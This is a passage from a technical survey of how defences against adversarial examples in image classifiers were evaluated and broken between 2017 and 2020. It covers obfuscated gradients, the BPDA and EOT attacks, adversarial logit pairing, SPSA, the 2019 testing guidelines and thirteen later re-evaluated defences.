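| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter only | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST the combination was 23% harder to fool than the stronger of its two components. On CIFAR-10 it appeared easier to fool than colour reduction alone, with a distance of 0.601 against 0.945. But the images that fool the combined detector get the same wrong label with and without squeezing, so they also fool colour reduction alone, and the 0.945 must be too high. Rounding colours leaves a gradient of zero, so the team had searched on a copy of the network without the rounding until they found images that also fooled the network with it. This search evidently missed closer images, which made colour reduction look stronger than it was.

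The other purpose-built defence combines a general classifier with specialists, each trained on a subset of the labels, and accepts an answer only if they agree. He et al. report that fooling all of them took 81.2% more distance than fooling an ordinary MNIST network, a rise from 1.38 to 2.50. But 1.38 appears to be the distance for reaching any wrong label, and 2.50 is for reaching a particular one, which is harder. If the attacker's goal were the same in both cases, the increase would probably be smaller.

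### Testing at the end of 2017

By the end of 2017 the standard attack had changed. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes the Carlini–Wagner attacks as more effective than all earlier ones, and its detector was tested against them within weeks of being proposed. Mądry's group had published adversarial training with many-step attacks, and had attacked the defended network itself. Carlini and Wagner had recommended testing with a strong iterative attack, showing that an attacker who knows the defence fails, reporting detection and false-alarm rates separately, evaluating on more than MNIST, and releasing the code. They say these steps may seem obvious, but that most of the papers they examined had taken none of them. The code for seven of the ten detectors was unavailable, even on request.

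Adaptive testing spread more slowly than the Carlini–Wagner attack. In the follow-up test, feature squeezing had a reported detection accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against Carlini–Wagner inputs, but the attacker did not know about the detector.

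## 2018: Seven of nine new defences worked by hiding gradients

By the start of 2018, researchers were routinely testing new defences with many-step attacks, and several seemed to hold. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine of them, all from papers at that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Seven scored well because attacks could not use their gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

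The three researchers call the effect "obfuscated gradients". It is a form of gradient masking that comes from the design of the defence, whereas the networks in Tramèr's single-step experiments had learned misleading gradients during training. It takes three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation such as rounding or causes numerical errors. Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices on every run, so each gradient applies to only one of the many networks the attacker might face. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that feed their output back into themselves many times. The gradient is then a product of many factors, so it shrinks to almost nothing or grows too large to use.

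### Nine defences, each on its own terms

Athalye and his co-authors selected the accepted papers that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out two papers with proofs and one, on ensemble adversarial training, that claimed only black-box security. They included a detector by Xingjun Ma and co-authors, who had argued that it was hard to evade but had not offered it as a defence.

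Each attack stayed inside the threat model of the paper it tested, with the same data, norm and perturbation budget. It is often easy to fool a network with an invisible change slightly over that budget, but doing so would not contradict the paper's claim. The attacker knew the network's parameters, the defence and the distribution of any random numbers, though not the numbers drawn at test time. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the team attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, they used 1,000 random images and had to make the network give each one a randomly chosen label, which is harder. They ran each attack for as many gradient steps as it needed to converge, from 100 to 10,000.

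Most of the nine defences alter the image or the network at test time. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman et al., 2018) turns each pixel value into a string of bits. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon et al., 2018) switches off random units in the network. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie et al., 2017) resizes and pads the image at random. *PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) moves each image towards more typical pixel values, and Defense-GAN replaces the image with the nearest one a trained image generator can produce.

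| Defence | Data and budget | Cause | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Shattered | 79% | 30% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | Shattered | Over 60% | 0% |
| Ma's detector | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Shattered | Own adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
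| Activation pruning | CIFAR-10, about 0.015 | Stochastic | 51% | 9% (0% at 0.031) |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, $\ell_2$ | Vanishing | Over 95% | 55% |
| Many-step adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | None | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | None | 16% | 15% |

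Budgets use the $\ell_\infty$ norm unless marked otherwise, and pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8/255. The claimed figures are not comparable with one another. Xie's 32.8%, for instance, is a share of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, and the Defense-GAN figure comes from an attack with no limit on distance. Athalye and colleagues count only Defense-GAN as partially broken. The adversarially trained thermometer network also kept some accuracy, but less than adversarial training gives without the encoding.

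### A stand-in for the missing gradient

Many defences pass the image through a function $g$ and hand the result to an ordinary classifier $f$. Suppose $g$ rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist, so a gradient attack on $f(g(x))$ never changes the image. Small changes can still fool $f$, because raising a pixel from 0.62 to 0.66 changes the value $f$ receives from 0.6 to 0.7.

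Athalye's team get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through the network: a forward pass from the input to the loss, and a backward pass that multiplies derivatives on the way back to the input. BPDA sends the forward pass through the real defence and uses a smooth substitute on the backward pass only. Since a preprocessor is supposed to leave an image looking much as it did, $g(x)\approx x$, and the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. This gives

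$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

In the rounding example, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 0.6. If the loss rises with the pixel value there, the attacker adds a little to 0.62 and repeats. After a few steps the value passes 0.65 and the defence's output jumps. The gradient used at each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA generally needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

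The attack works better when the forward pass uses the real defence rather than the substitute. When the team used the substitute on both passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend. A 2017 attack on colour rounding by He and colleagues had also left the rounding out of its search, and it missed adversarial images closer to the originals.

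Chuan Guo and co-authors had studied five image transformations. BPDA with the identity function was enough to defeat two of them, JPEG compression and a reduction in colour levels. Two others are random as well as non-differentiable. One drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly, and the other rebuilds the image from patches of clean images. The team attacked these two by combining BPDA with the averaging method described below. Averaging alone defeated the fifth, random cropping. Against the strongest of the five, at the smallest budget that Guo's group had considered, the attack produced the target label on every image.

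Ma's detector has a derivative that one can compute, and it still misleads. The detector looks at the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ from an input to its $k$ nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images and calculates

$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

This "local intrinsic dimensionality" tends to be larger for adversarial inputs. Ma's team tried to evade the detector by adding a penalty for large values to the attack's loss, and the attack never succeeded. According to Athalye and colleagues, the penalty's gradient depends on the input's current neighbours, which are not the neighbours it would have at the best solution. Athalye's team ignored the detector and made images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. An attack that ignored the detector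 did better than one designed to evade it, so the adaptive attack was searching badly.

### How thermometer encoding turned a loss into a gain

Thermometer encoding, of which Goodfellow was a co-inventor, was meant to break the near-linear behaviour to which Goodfellow had attributed adversarial examples in 2014. It replaces a pixel value $x$ with $l$ bits:

$$\tau(x)_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x>k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad k=1,\dots,l$$

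With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.69 changes nothing, and raising it past 0.7 switches on the seventh bit.

An ordinary gradient cannot pass through this step, so Buckman's team built an adaptive white-box attack against their own defence. Most earlier defenders had not done this. The attack treats the code for each pixel as a set of probabilities over the possible levels, follows the gradient with respect to those probabilities, and gradually concentrates the probability on one level. The team used it both to test their networks and to generate inputs for adversarial training.

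Athalye's team used BPDA with a ramp in place of each step:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big)$$

Each ramp is flat up to $k/l$ and has a slope of 1 beyond it. At 0.66 the first six ramps are rising and the other four are flat, so the attacker sums the loss's derivatives with respect to six bits that are already on. This is crude, since a small increase would actually change only the seventh bit, but it is good enough over many steps. On a network without adversarial training, Buckman's attack left 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. BPDA left 1% at about half that budget and 0% at the full budget, no better than an undefended network.

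The result with adversarial training is worse for the defence, because here the encoding did measurable harm.

| CIFAR-10, budget 0.031 | Buckman's comparison | Athalye's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 50.0% | 47% |
| Adversarial training with thermometer encoding | 79.2% | 30% |
| Apparent effect of the encoding | +29 points | −17 points |

Buckman's comparison looks fair because both networks faced the same budget, seven attack steps and an attack suited to their input format. But if the accuracies in the right-hand column, which are upper bounds, are treated as the true ones, the attacks overstated accuracy by about 3 points on the ordinary network and 49 on the encoded one. The measured gain of 29 points then combines a true drop of 17 points with a 46-point increase in the overstatement.

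Athalye and colleagues attributed the harm to the training. The encoded network had learned to resist the comparatively weak inputs from Buckman's attack, so it never had to adapt to stronger ones. The weak attack therefore produced a worse model and also hid how poor that model was.

Buckman's team had also attacked the thermometer-encoded network with inputs made on an ordinary adversarially trained network, and these transfer attacks cut its accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker can use those inputs too, so the paper's own results showed, before BPDA was developed, that the 79% was at least 12 points too high.

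### Averaging over the defender's random choices

If a defence transforms the input at random, a perturbation that works for one draw may fail for the next. The attacker therefore wants one that works on average. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and others had introduced in 2017, computes the gradient of that average:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

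Here $T$ is the distribution of random transformations, and $t_1,\dots,t_k$ are samples the attacker draws from it again at every gradient step. The same formula also applies to randomness inside the network.

Xie's defence shows why the fresh draws matter. Resizing and padding give 12,528 possible patterns for each image. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* describes attacking all of them at once as "computationally impossible", because it would take extremely long and might not converge. Xie's team instead chose 21 fixed patterns and searched for images that fooled the network under those. On Inception v3, the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% under the 21 patterns, but accuracy on the same images was 62.9% under randomly drawn patterns. The images were evidently fitted to the fixed patterns. An attack using a single large gradient step left accuracy at 30.4%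 under the fixed patterns and 32.8% under random ones, and was the strongest attack Xie's team found against that network.

The attacker does not need all 12,528 patterns, because an average is easy to estimate from a sample. EOT draws a new sample at each step, so the attack cannot overfit to a fixed set of patterns. With a maximum change of 0.031, slightly less than the 10/255 used for the 32.8% figure, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0%. They also reached the chosen wrong label every time, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network got the image wrong in all ten runs.

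Activation pruning puts the randomness inside the network. Dhillon and colleagues treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the defender may do best by being unpredictable. In each layer, their method makes $r$ random draws among the units, choosing unit $j$ with probability $p_j$, proportional to the size of its output. It sets the outputs of units it never drew to zero and multiplies the others by $1/(1-(1-p_j)^r)$, which keeps every unit's average output unchanged. The method can be added to a trained network without retraining.

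Athalye's team object that Dhillon and colleagues attacked their defence with a single gradient step, and that a gradient from one random draw is of little use. This is slightly unfair, because Dhillon and colleagues derive the averaged gradient, estimate it by sampling in their FGSM tests, and plot one iterative attack, which they found noisy and computationally demanding. But most of their evidence comes from one-step attacks, which were weak even against the undefended network. That network still classified 56.4% of images correctly when each pixel could change by 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. The difference between the defended and undefended networks' scores is therefore a poor guide to how much the defence really helped.

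The new attack took many steps and averaged ten draws at each one. It also needed a numerical fix, because the gradients exploded when the defence divided by numbers very close to zero. Those numbers were probably denominators in the scaling factor above, which are tiny for units that the method almost never draws. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

### Defences that run a search of their own

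PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, a model that estimates how probable each pixel value is given the pixels before it. The defence replaces the image's values one at a time, each with the most probable value within 16 of the original on the 0-to-255 scale. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned image. At an attack budget of 8 on that scale, an undefended network scored 0%, and the same network with PixelDefend scored 46%. Combined with adversarial training, PixelDefend scored up to 70%, while the best rival defence in the same tests scored 32%.

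Song's team did try to attack the whole system by writing out the purification as one very deep network and running a many-step gradient attack through it, which took about ten hours for 100 images. The gradients vanished, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. *PixelDefend* presents this as evidence that adversarial examples against the full system are hard to find, although the team also released its code and invited others to attack it. The attack did not test the defence, because it would also have returned the images unchanged against a completely vulnerable model with a vanishing gradient.

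BPDA avoids backpropagating through the deep computation by treating the purification as the identity function on the backward pass, which works because the purified image is close to the original. The attack reduced accuracy to 9%. Athalye's team also added PixelDefend to a network adversarially trained with Mądry's method and found the combination no more robust than the network alone.

Defense-GAN is similar but uses a different kind of search. Its generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture of a digit. To classify an image $x$, the defence runs gradient descent to find the $z$ whose picture $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, then labels that picture with the classifier $f$. An attacker who differentiates through the whole descent again gets useless gradients. Reparameterization avoids this by writing the input as $x=h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the defence's search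 $g$ leaves unchanged, so $g(h(z))=h(z)$. The attacker can then ignore the search and use the gradient of $f(h(z))$.

For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator itself, and the attack minimises

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell\big(G(z)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the classifier gets the picture wrong, and $c$ sets its weight. This found an adversarial image for every digit, at 1.46 times the average distance needed without a defence. If Defense-GAN did its search perfectly, it would leave these images alone and misclassify all of them. In practice the search is imperfect and shifts them slightly, which is enough to spoil the attack. The team fell back on BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images, and that is where the 55% in the table comes from. So the part of the defence that survived owes something to a flaw in its own search, and an attack that modelled the flaw might well do better.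 Reparameterization showed that the principle of the defence was unsound, but BPDA produced the published scores for both PixelDefend and Defense-GAN.

### Why many-step adversarial training held up

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack's search for the most damaging permitted change $\delta$, and the outer minimisation is the training. Each training step treats the inputs that PGD finds as fixed data.

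Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, explains why this should work even though the worst input changes whenever the parameters do. For sufficiently smooth functions, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to $\theta$ equals the gradient of the loss at the input that attains the maximum, so one can hold that input fixed while computing the step. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss still fell steadily in the team's experiments.

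Adversarial training depends on solving the inner problem well. Single-step training solves it badly, and so did the attack that Buckman's team used for training. To test PGD, Mądry's team ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. This suggests that a gradient attack would gain little from searching longer, though the team acknowledge that there could be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient methods rarely reach.

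Stronger attacks also lowered accuracy more in their tests, as one would expect. Accuracy fell as the attack took more gradient steps, and it was 64.2% on PGD inputs made on an independently trained copy of the CIFAR-10 network, higher than under any attack on the network itself. Athalye's team attacked the network and measured 47% accuracy, in line with the claim. They note that others had found adversarial training difficult at ImageNet scale, and that training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks gives only limited protection under other norms.

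Cascade adversarial training, by Taesik Na and co-authors, trains a second network partly on attack inputs made for a first one. Its claim also held up, with 15% accuracy under attack on re-testing compared with the 16% originally reported. The reported figure was low because Na's group had tested the defence properly, using the Carlini–Wagner attack. The defence is still weak, since Mądry's method keeps over 70% accuracy at the same attack budget.

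### Five warning signs

From these cases Athalye and colleagues drew up a list of results that suggest an attack is failing because of the gradients.

| Warning sign | Why it points to a bad search |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat many-step attacks | More steps should find at least as high a loss, unless the search gets stuck |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
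| An attack with no limit on distance succeeds on fewer than 100% of images | With no limit, the attacker could replace the image with one of a different class |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | Following a useful gradient should beat guessing, even with 100,000 guesses |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The larger budget permits every change that the smaller one did |

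In every row, an attacker with fewer options or a cruder method does at least as well as one who should do better. The stronger attack therefore falls short of what it should achieve by at least the difference between the two results. For thermometer encoding, the transfer result showed a shortfall of at least 12 points.

Several of the nine papers contained such signs. The attack on Defense-GAN had no distance limit and should have succeeded on every image, but it fooled the weakest version on 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%. Ma's adaptive attack also had no distance limit, and it succeeded on no images. Against Xie's defence, the single-step attack left accuracy at 32.8%, while the many-step Carlini–Wagner attack left it at 62.9%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the others because the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works instead of using up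 a fixed budget.

The signs can also appear by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data that became so confident that they output exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. As with defensive distillation, the limits of floating-point numbers turned the gradients to zero. On one network, the attack's results went both up and down as the budget grew. Using such a network as the "before" model would make a defence's gain look too small.

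### A defence that passes all five checks

Athalye and colleagues had warned that the five behaviours might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that used it this way and gives a counterexample.

Their example is parametric noise injection, a 2019 defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values. The network learns during adversarial training how much noise to add. The defence's inventors had checked for the five signs and found none. Popovic's team trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, then attacked them using ten-step PGD with five random starting points and a budget of 4/255.

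| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with gradients averaged over 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 78.1% | 50.9% | No randomness to average |
| With noise added to the weights | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise appears to add 9.7 points of robust accuracy. Once the attacker averages out the noise, the network with noise is 6.4 points worse than the one without it. Popovic and colleagues tried five variants of the noise on this architecture and three on another, at two budgets each. In all 16 cases, the noise raised accuracy under ordinary PGD and lowered it under PGD with averaging. One possible reason, suggested by the rise in clean accuracy, is that the noise also weakened the attacks used in training. The network would then have received milder adversarial training, which would tend to leave it more accurate on clean images and less robust.

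The checklist probably misses this because moderate noise makes gradients less accurate without making them useless. Attacks with many steps still outperform those with one, white-box attacks still outperform transferred ones, and larger budgets still make attacks more successful. The results are therefore in the expected order, even though all the gradient attacks are weaker than they should be. Popovic's team recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the list, but caution that the longer list may not catch everything either.

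*Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of attacks on an object detector, still uses the old reasoning. Part of its argument against hidden gradients is that transfer attacks did almost nothing while white-box attacks had a large effect, but noise injection passes the same check. A failed transfer attack is also weak evidence because the other model may have been too different. The study has other evidence, including a steady trend as the attack gets stronger, but leaves a full adaptive evaluation to future work.

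*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a randomised defence for image classifiers, goes further. It uses BPDA and EOT to compute gradients, then compares them with what the loss actually does when the input moves a small distance $\eta$ in a random direction $v$:

$$v^{\top}\nabla_x L(x,y)\quad\text{against}\quad\frac{L(x+\eta v,\,y)-L(x-\eta v,\,y)}{2\eta}$$

The two agreed closely for steps of 0.01 down to 0.0001, and the gradients were neither close to zero nor enormous. This is good evidence that the gradients are correct at the image. But a correct gradient can still point an attack in the wrong direction if the loss bends sharply a short distance from the image, as it did in Tramèr's single-step networks. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 4/255 lets an attacker move a typical ImageNet input (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) an $\ell_2$ distance of about 6, which is 600 times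 the longest step in this check.

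## 2018 to 2020: Rules for testing defences, and thirteen defences that failed despite them

Athalye and colleagues had found no way to break many-step adversarial training, but they noted that it was hard to scale up to ImageNet. A month later, three researchers at Google reported that they had scaled it up and found an addition that made it far more effective. The addition left the network's gradients available to any attacker, since it did not round, randomise or purify anything. Even so, the reported robustness disappeared when somebody ran the attack for longer.

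### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial training teaches a network to give an image and its attacked copy the same label. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, also asked for similar logits. Their method minimises

$$J(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}D\big(f(x_i),\,f(\tilde x_i)\big)$$

where $J$ is the usual loss on a mixture of clean and attacked images, $\tilde x_i$ is the attacked copy of $x_i$, $f$ gives the logits, $D$ measures how far apart two sets of logits are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. Training on ImageNet took about six days on some fifty processors.

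The attacker had to produce a particular wrong label while changing each pixel by at most 16/255. The lowest accuracy over eight attacks was 0.7% for an ordinary network, 3.9% for one with adversarial training, and 27.9% for one with adversarial training and logit pairing. Four of the attacks took a single gradient step. The other four took at most 10 steps and moved each pixel by no more than 2/255 per step. Reaching the 16/255 limit from the original image takes eight steps of that size, which leaves at most two for changing direction.

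In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) used the code and models that Kannan's team had released. The code ran 20 attack steps by default, and raising that to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. Kannan's team accepted this result but said that the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released. The drop from 27.9% to 0.6% may therefore compare two different networks.

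Engstrom's team also attacked an ordinary network, which makes their result easy to interpret. At a perturbation size of 16/255, both networks had an accuracy of roughly 0%. The attack needed more steps on the network with logit pairing, and plots of that network's loss around test images were bumpier. Logit pairing had made adversarial examples slower to find but had not removed them.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) varied the attack's search on several networks. The table gives the results for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, again with a budget of 16/255 and an attack that aims for a chosen wrong label. A "start" is a random point from which the attack begins, and an image counts as broken if the attack succeeds from any start.

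| Training | Clean accuracy | 10 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Logit pairing, released model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial, half the images clean | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| The same with logit pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial, attacked images only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
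| The same with logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released model is the best of the six under the short attack but worse than every adversarially trained network under the long one. (Its high clean accuracy probably comes more from earlier training on the full ImageNet than from pairing.) In the two rows for half-clean training, the measured gain from pairing is 1.2 points under the short attack and 4.1 under the long one, so the weak test understated the gain, as can happen when an attack is too weak against both models. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that pairing may add some robustness, though much less than Kannan's team had claimed, and they leave open whether even that gain is real.

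Kannan's team also proposed two methods that take less computation and need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to randomly paired clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 76.5/255, a network trained with logit squeezing kept 70.6% accuracy against PGD with its default settings of 40 steps of size 2.55 from one start. Its accuracy fell to 39.0% with 200 steps of size 50, and to 5.0% with 10,000 starts.

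Using this many starts matters because, for some images, the search finds a successful attack from only a few starting points. If each start succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $r$ starts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^r$. For $p=0.001$, this probability is 0.1% with one start, 1% with ten, and over 99.99% with 10,000. A tester who sees little change after ten starts could easily mistake such an image for a robust one.

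### SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients

Uesato and colleagues had meanwhile built an attack that works even where the gradient is missing or useless. It uses SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an optimisation method from 1992. For each pixel value the attack picks $+1$ or $-1$ at random, which gives a direction $v$. It then compares the loss a short distance $\delta$ along $v$ with the loss the same distance the other way, and averages over $n$ such directions:

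$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{J(x+\delta v_i)-J(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i$$

Here $J$ is the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit, and the attack tries to push it below zero. A single direction shows little about any one pixel because all the pixels change at once. Over many directions, the effects of the other pixels are positive as often as negative and cancel out, leaving each pixel's own slope. Because $\delta$ is a finite distance, the estimate can also detect a change in $J$ beyond a rounding step or a small bump, which an exact gradient would miss.

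The attack needs a lot of computation. Uesato's team used batches of 8,192 samples for up to 100 steps, or more than 800,000 evaluations of the model for a difficult image. Smaller batches can make even an undefended network look partly robust. On an undefended ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 2/255, accuracy after up to 300 steps was 29% with batches of 256, 21% with 512, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192.

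The next table compares several defences' accuracy in a first test with their accuracy under a longer or better search. For the last four, the first accuracy comes from the critics' own reruns, so it can differ from the figure in the original paper.

| Defence | Data and budget | First attack | Accuracy | Later attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | ImageNet, 16/255 | At most 10 steps | 27.9% | PGD, up to 1,000 steps | 0.6% |
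| Logit squeezing | MNIST, 76.5/255 | PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 70.6% | PGD, 200 steps, 10,000 starts | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | MNIST, 76.5/255 | PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 62.4% | PGD, 200 steps, 10,000 starts | 4.1% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | FGSM, 1 step, transferred | 75% | SPSA, up to 100 steps | 10% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | PGD, transferred | 15% | SPSA, up to 100 steps | 0% |

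SPSA soon became a routine check for gradient masking, because an attack without access to the gradients should not beat one that has it. Adversarial training passed this check. Uesato's network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports the same pattern for its strongest network, with 61.1% under PGD and 64.9% under 40 steps of SPSA, and cites this as further evidence against gradient masking.

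A pass is weaker evidence when SPSA itself searches poorly. Mosbach's team found that logit squeezing on MNIST kept 70.6% accuracy under default PGD and 54.1% under SPSA, so the check correctly gave a warning. But a thorough PGD search reduced accuracy to 5.0%. If SPSA and short PGD runs perform about equally badly on a loss surface, the check will find nothing.

### The rules of 2019

In February 2019 Carlini and colleagues drew on these experiences to write the guide to testing defences. Its authors include Athalye, who had helped break logit pairing, and Kurakin and Goodfellow, who had helped invent it. Much of the guide describes how a tester can get a good score by accident, and five of its rules apply directly to before-and-after comparisons.

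The simplest check is to double the number of attack steps. The guide combines this with a plot of the attack's success against the number of steps, continued until the curve is flat. Such a plot would have revealed the weakness of the released logit-pairing models within a few minutes. An attack generally needs more steps when the perturbation budget is larger and fewer when the step size is larger, so a number of steps that was ample in one test may be too small in the next.

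A second plot shows accuracy against the perturbation budget, and it must include budgets large enough for accuracy to fall to chance. On CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 makes most pictures unrecognisable, so if an attack still fails at that budget, the problem is in the attack. Attacks that minimise distance, such as the Carlini–Wagner attack, give the whole curve in one run, because accuracy at a budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images for which the attack needed a perturbation larger than $\varepsilon$. PGD needs a separate run for each budget, or a binary search for each image.

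The guide also recommends ablations, which means removing parts of a defence and attacking what is left. Defences usually include changes that aren't meant as protection, such as a layer that repairs a side effect of the main idea. If a network with only those changes still resists the attack, the changes are probably interfering with the attack. If a defence is random, the tester can fix the random numbers to a single draw. The attack should then succeed, and should become less successful as the tester gradually restores the randomness. If one constant is supposed to control the strength of the defence, a weak setting should leave the model vulnerable.

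A closely related rule is that the attack must work on a similar model without the defence. The undefended model must match the defended one in everything except the protection, because an attack may reduce a textbook network to 0% accuracy and still fail on any network with an unusual output layer, defended or not. A newly invented attack should also be tried on a defence that others have already broken, since it is easy to design an attack that never works on anything.

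Finally, the guide says to compare a new defence with the corrected results for earlier ones. If a paper claimed 99% accuracy and later attacks reduced it to 80%, the comparison should use 80%, because the original number is wrong. Kannan's team had done this well in one part of their paper. Tramèr's ensemble adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 66.6% against attackers who could not see the network. Kannan's team reduced this to 47.1% by attacking it with images made on their own network, and their table listed the lower figure beside their own defence's 46.7%. With the old figure, their defence would have looked 20 points worse, although the two were about level.

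Carlini and colleagues warn repeatedly against applying the list mechanically, calling its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some worthless defences would satisfy every item, and point out that Mądry's adversarial training, among the strongest defences then known, does not satisfy them all. The main task is still to work out which attack could defeat the particular defence and try it. They also estimate that one paper re-examines earlier defences for every ten that propose new ones.

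### Thirteen defences from major conferences

A year later, Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences from recent papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. They chose each defence to illustrate a different idea and published all thirteen results whatever the outcome. By their count, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. "Nearly all" is a little generous, since their case studies describe three of the thirteen papers as having no explicit adaptive evaluation. They circumvented all thirteen defences with well-known techniques, and twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the findings.

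| Defence | Original result | Result of the new attack | Weakness of the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% | Gradients valid only over tiny distances |
| The Odds are Odd | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected | Attack images had abnormal confidence or stability |
| Generative classifier | Above 0% even at 25/255 | 0% at 8/255 | Four terms in the score, of which one mattered |
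| Sparse Fourier transform | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Median of 14.8 pixels needed | Attacked the network without the preprocessing |
| New training loss | 24% | Under 0.5% | Standard attack loss did not suit the outputs |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Unstable arithmetic |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% | 10 steps |
| Low-precision ensemble | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 | No explicit adaptive attack |
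| Speech detector | Unlimited attack often failed | Succeeded every time | Probably a faulty implementation |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished perturbations, not gradients |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | Did not average over the randomness |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | Loss rewarded irrelevant changes |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Attack succeeded 8.5% of the time at 0.1 | 0% accuracy, none detected | PGD without the sign of the gradient |

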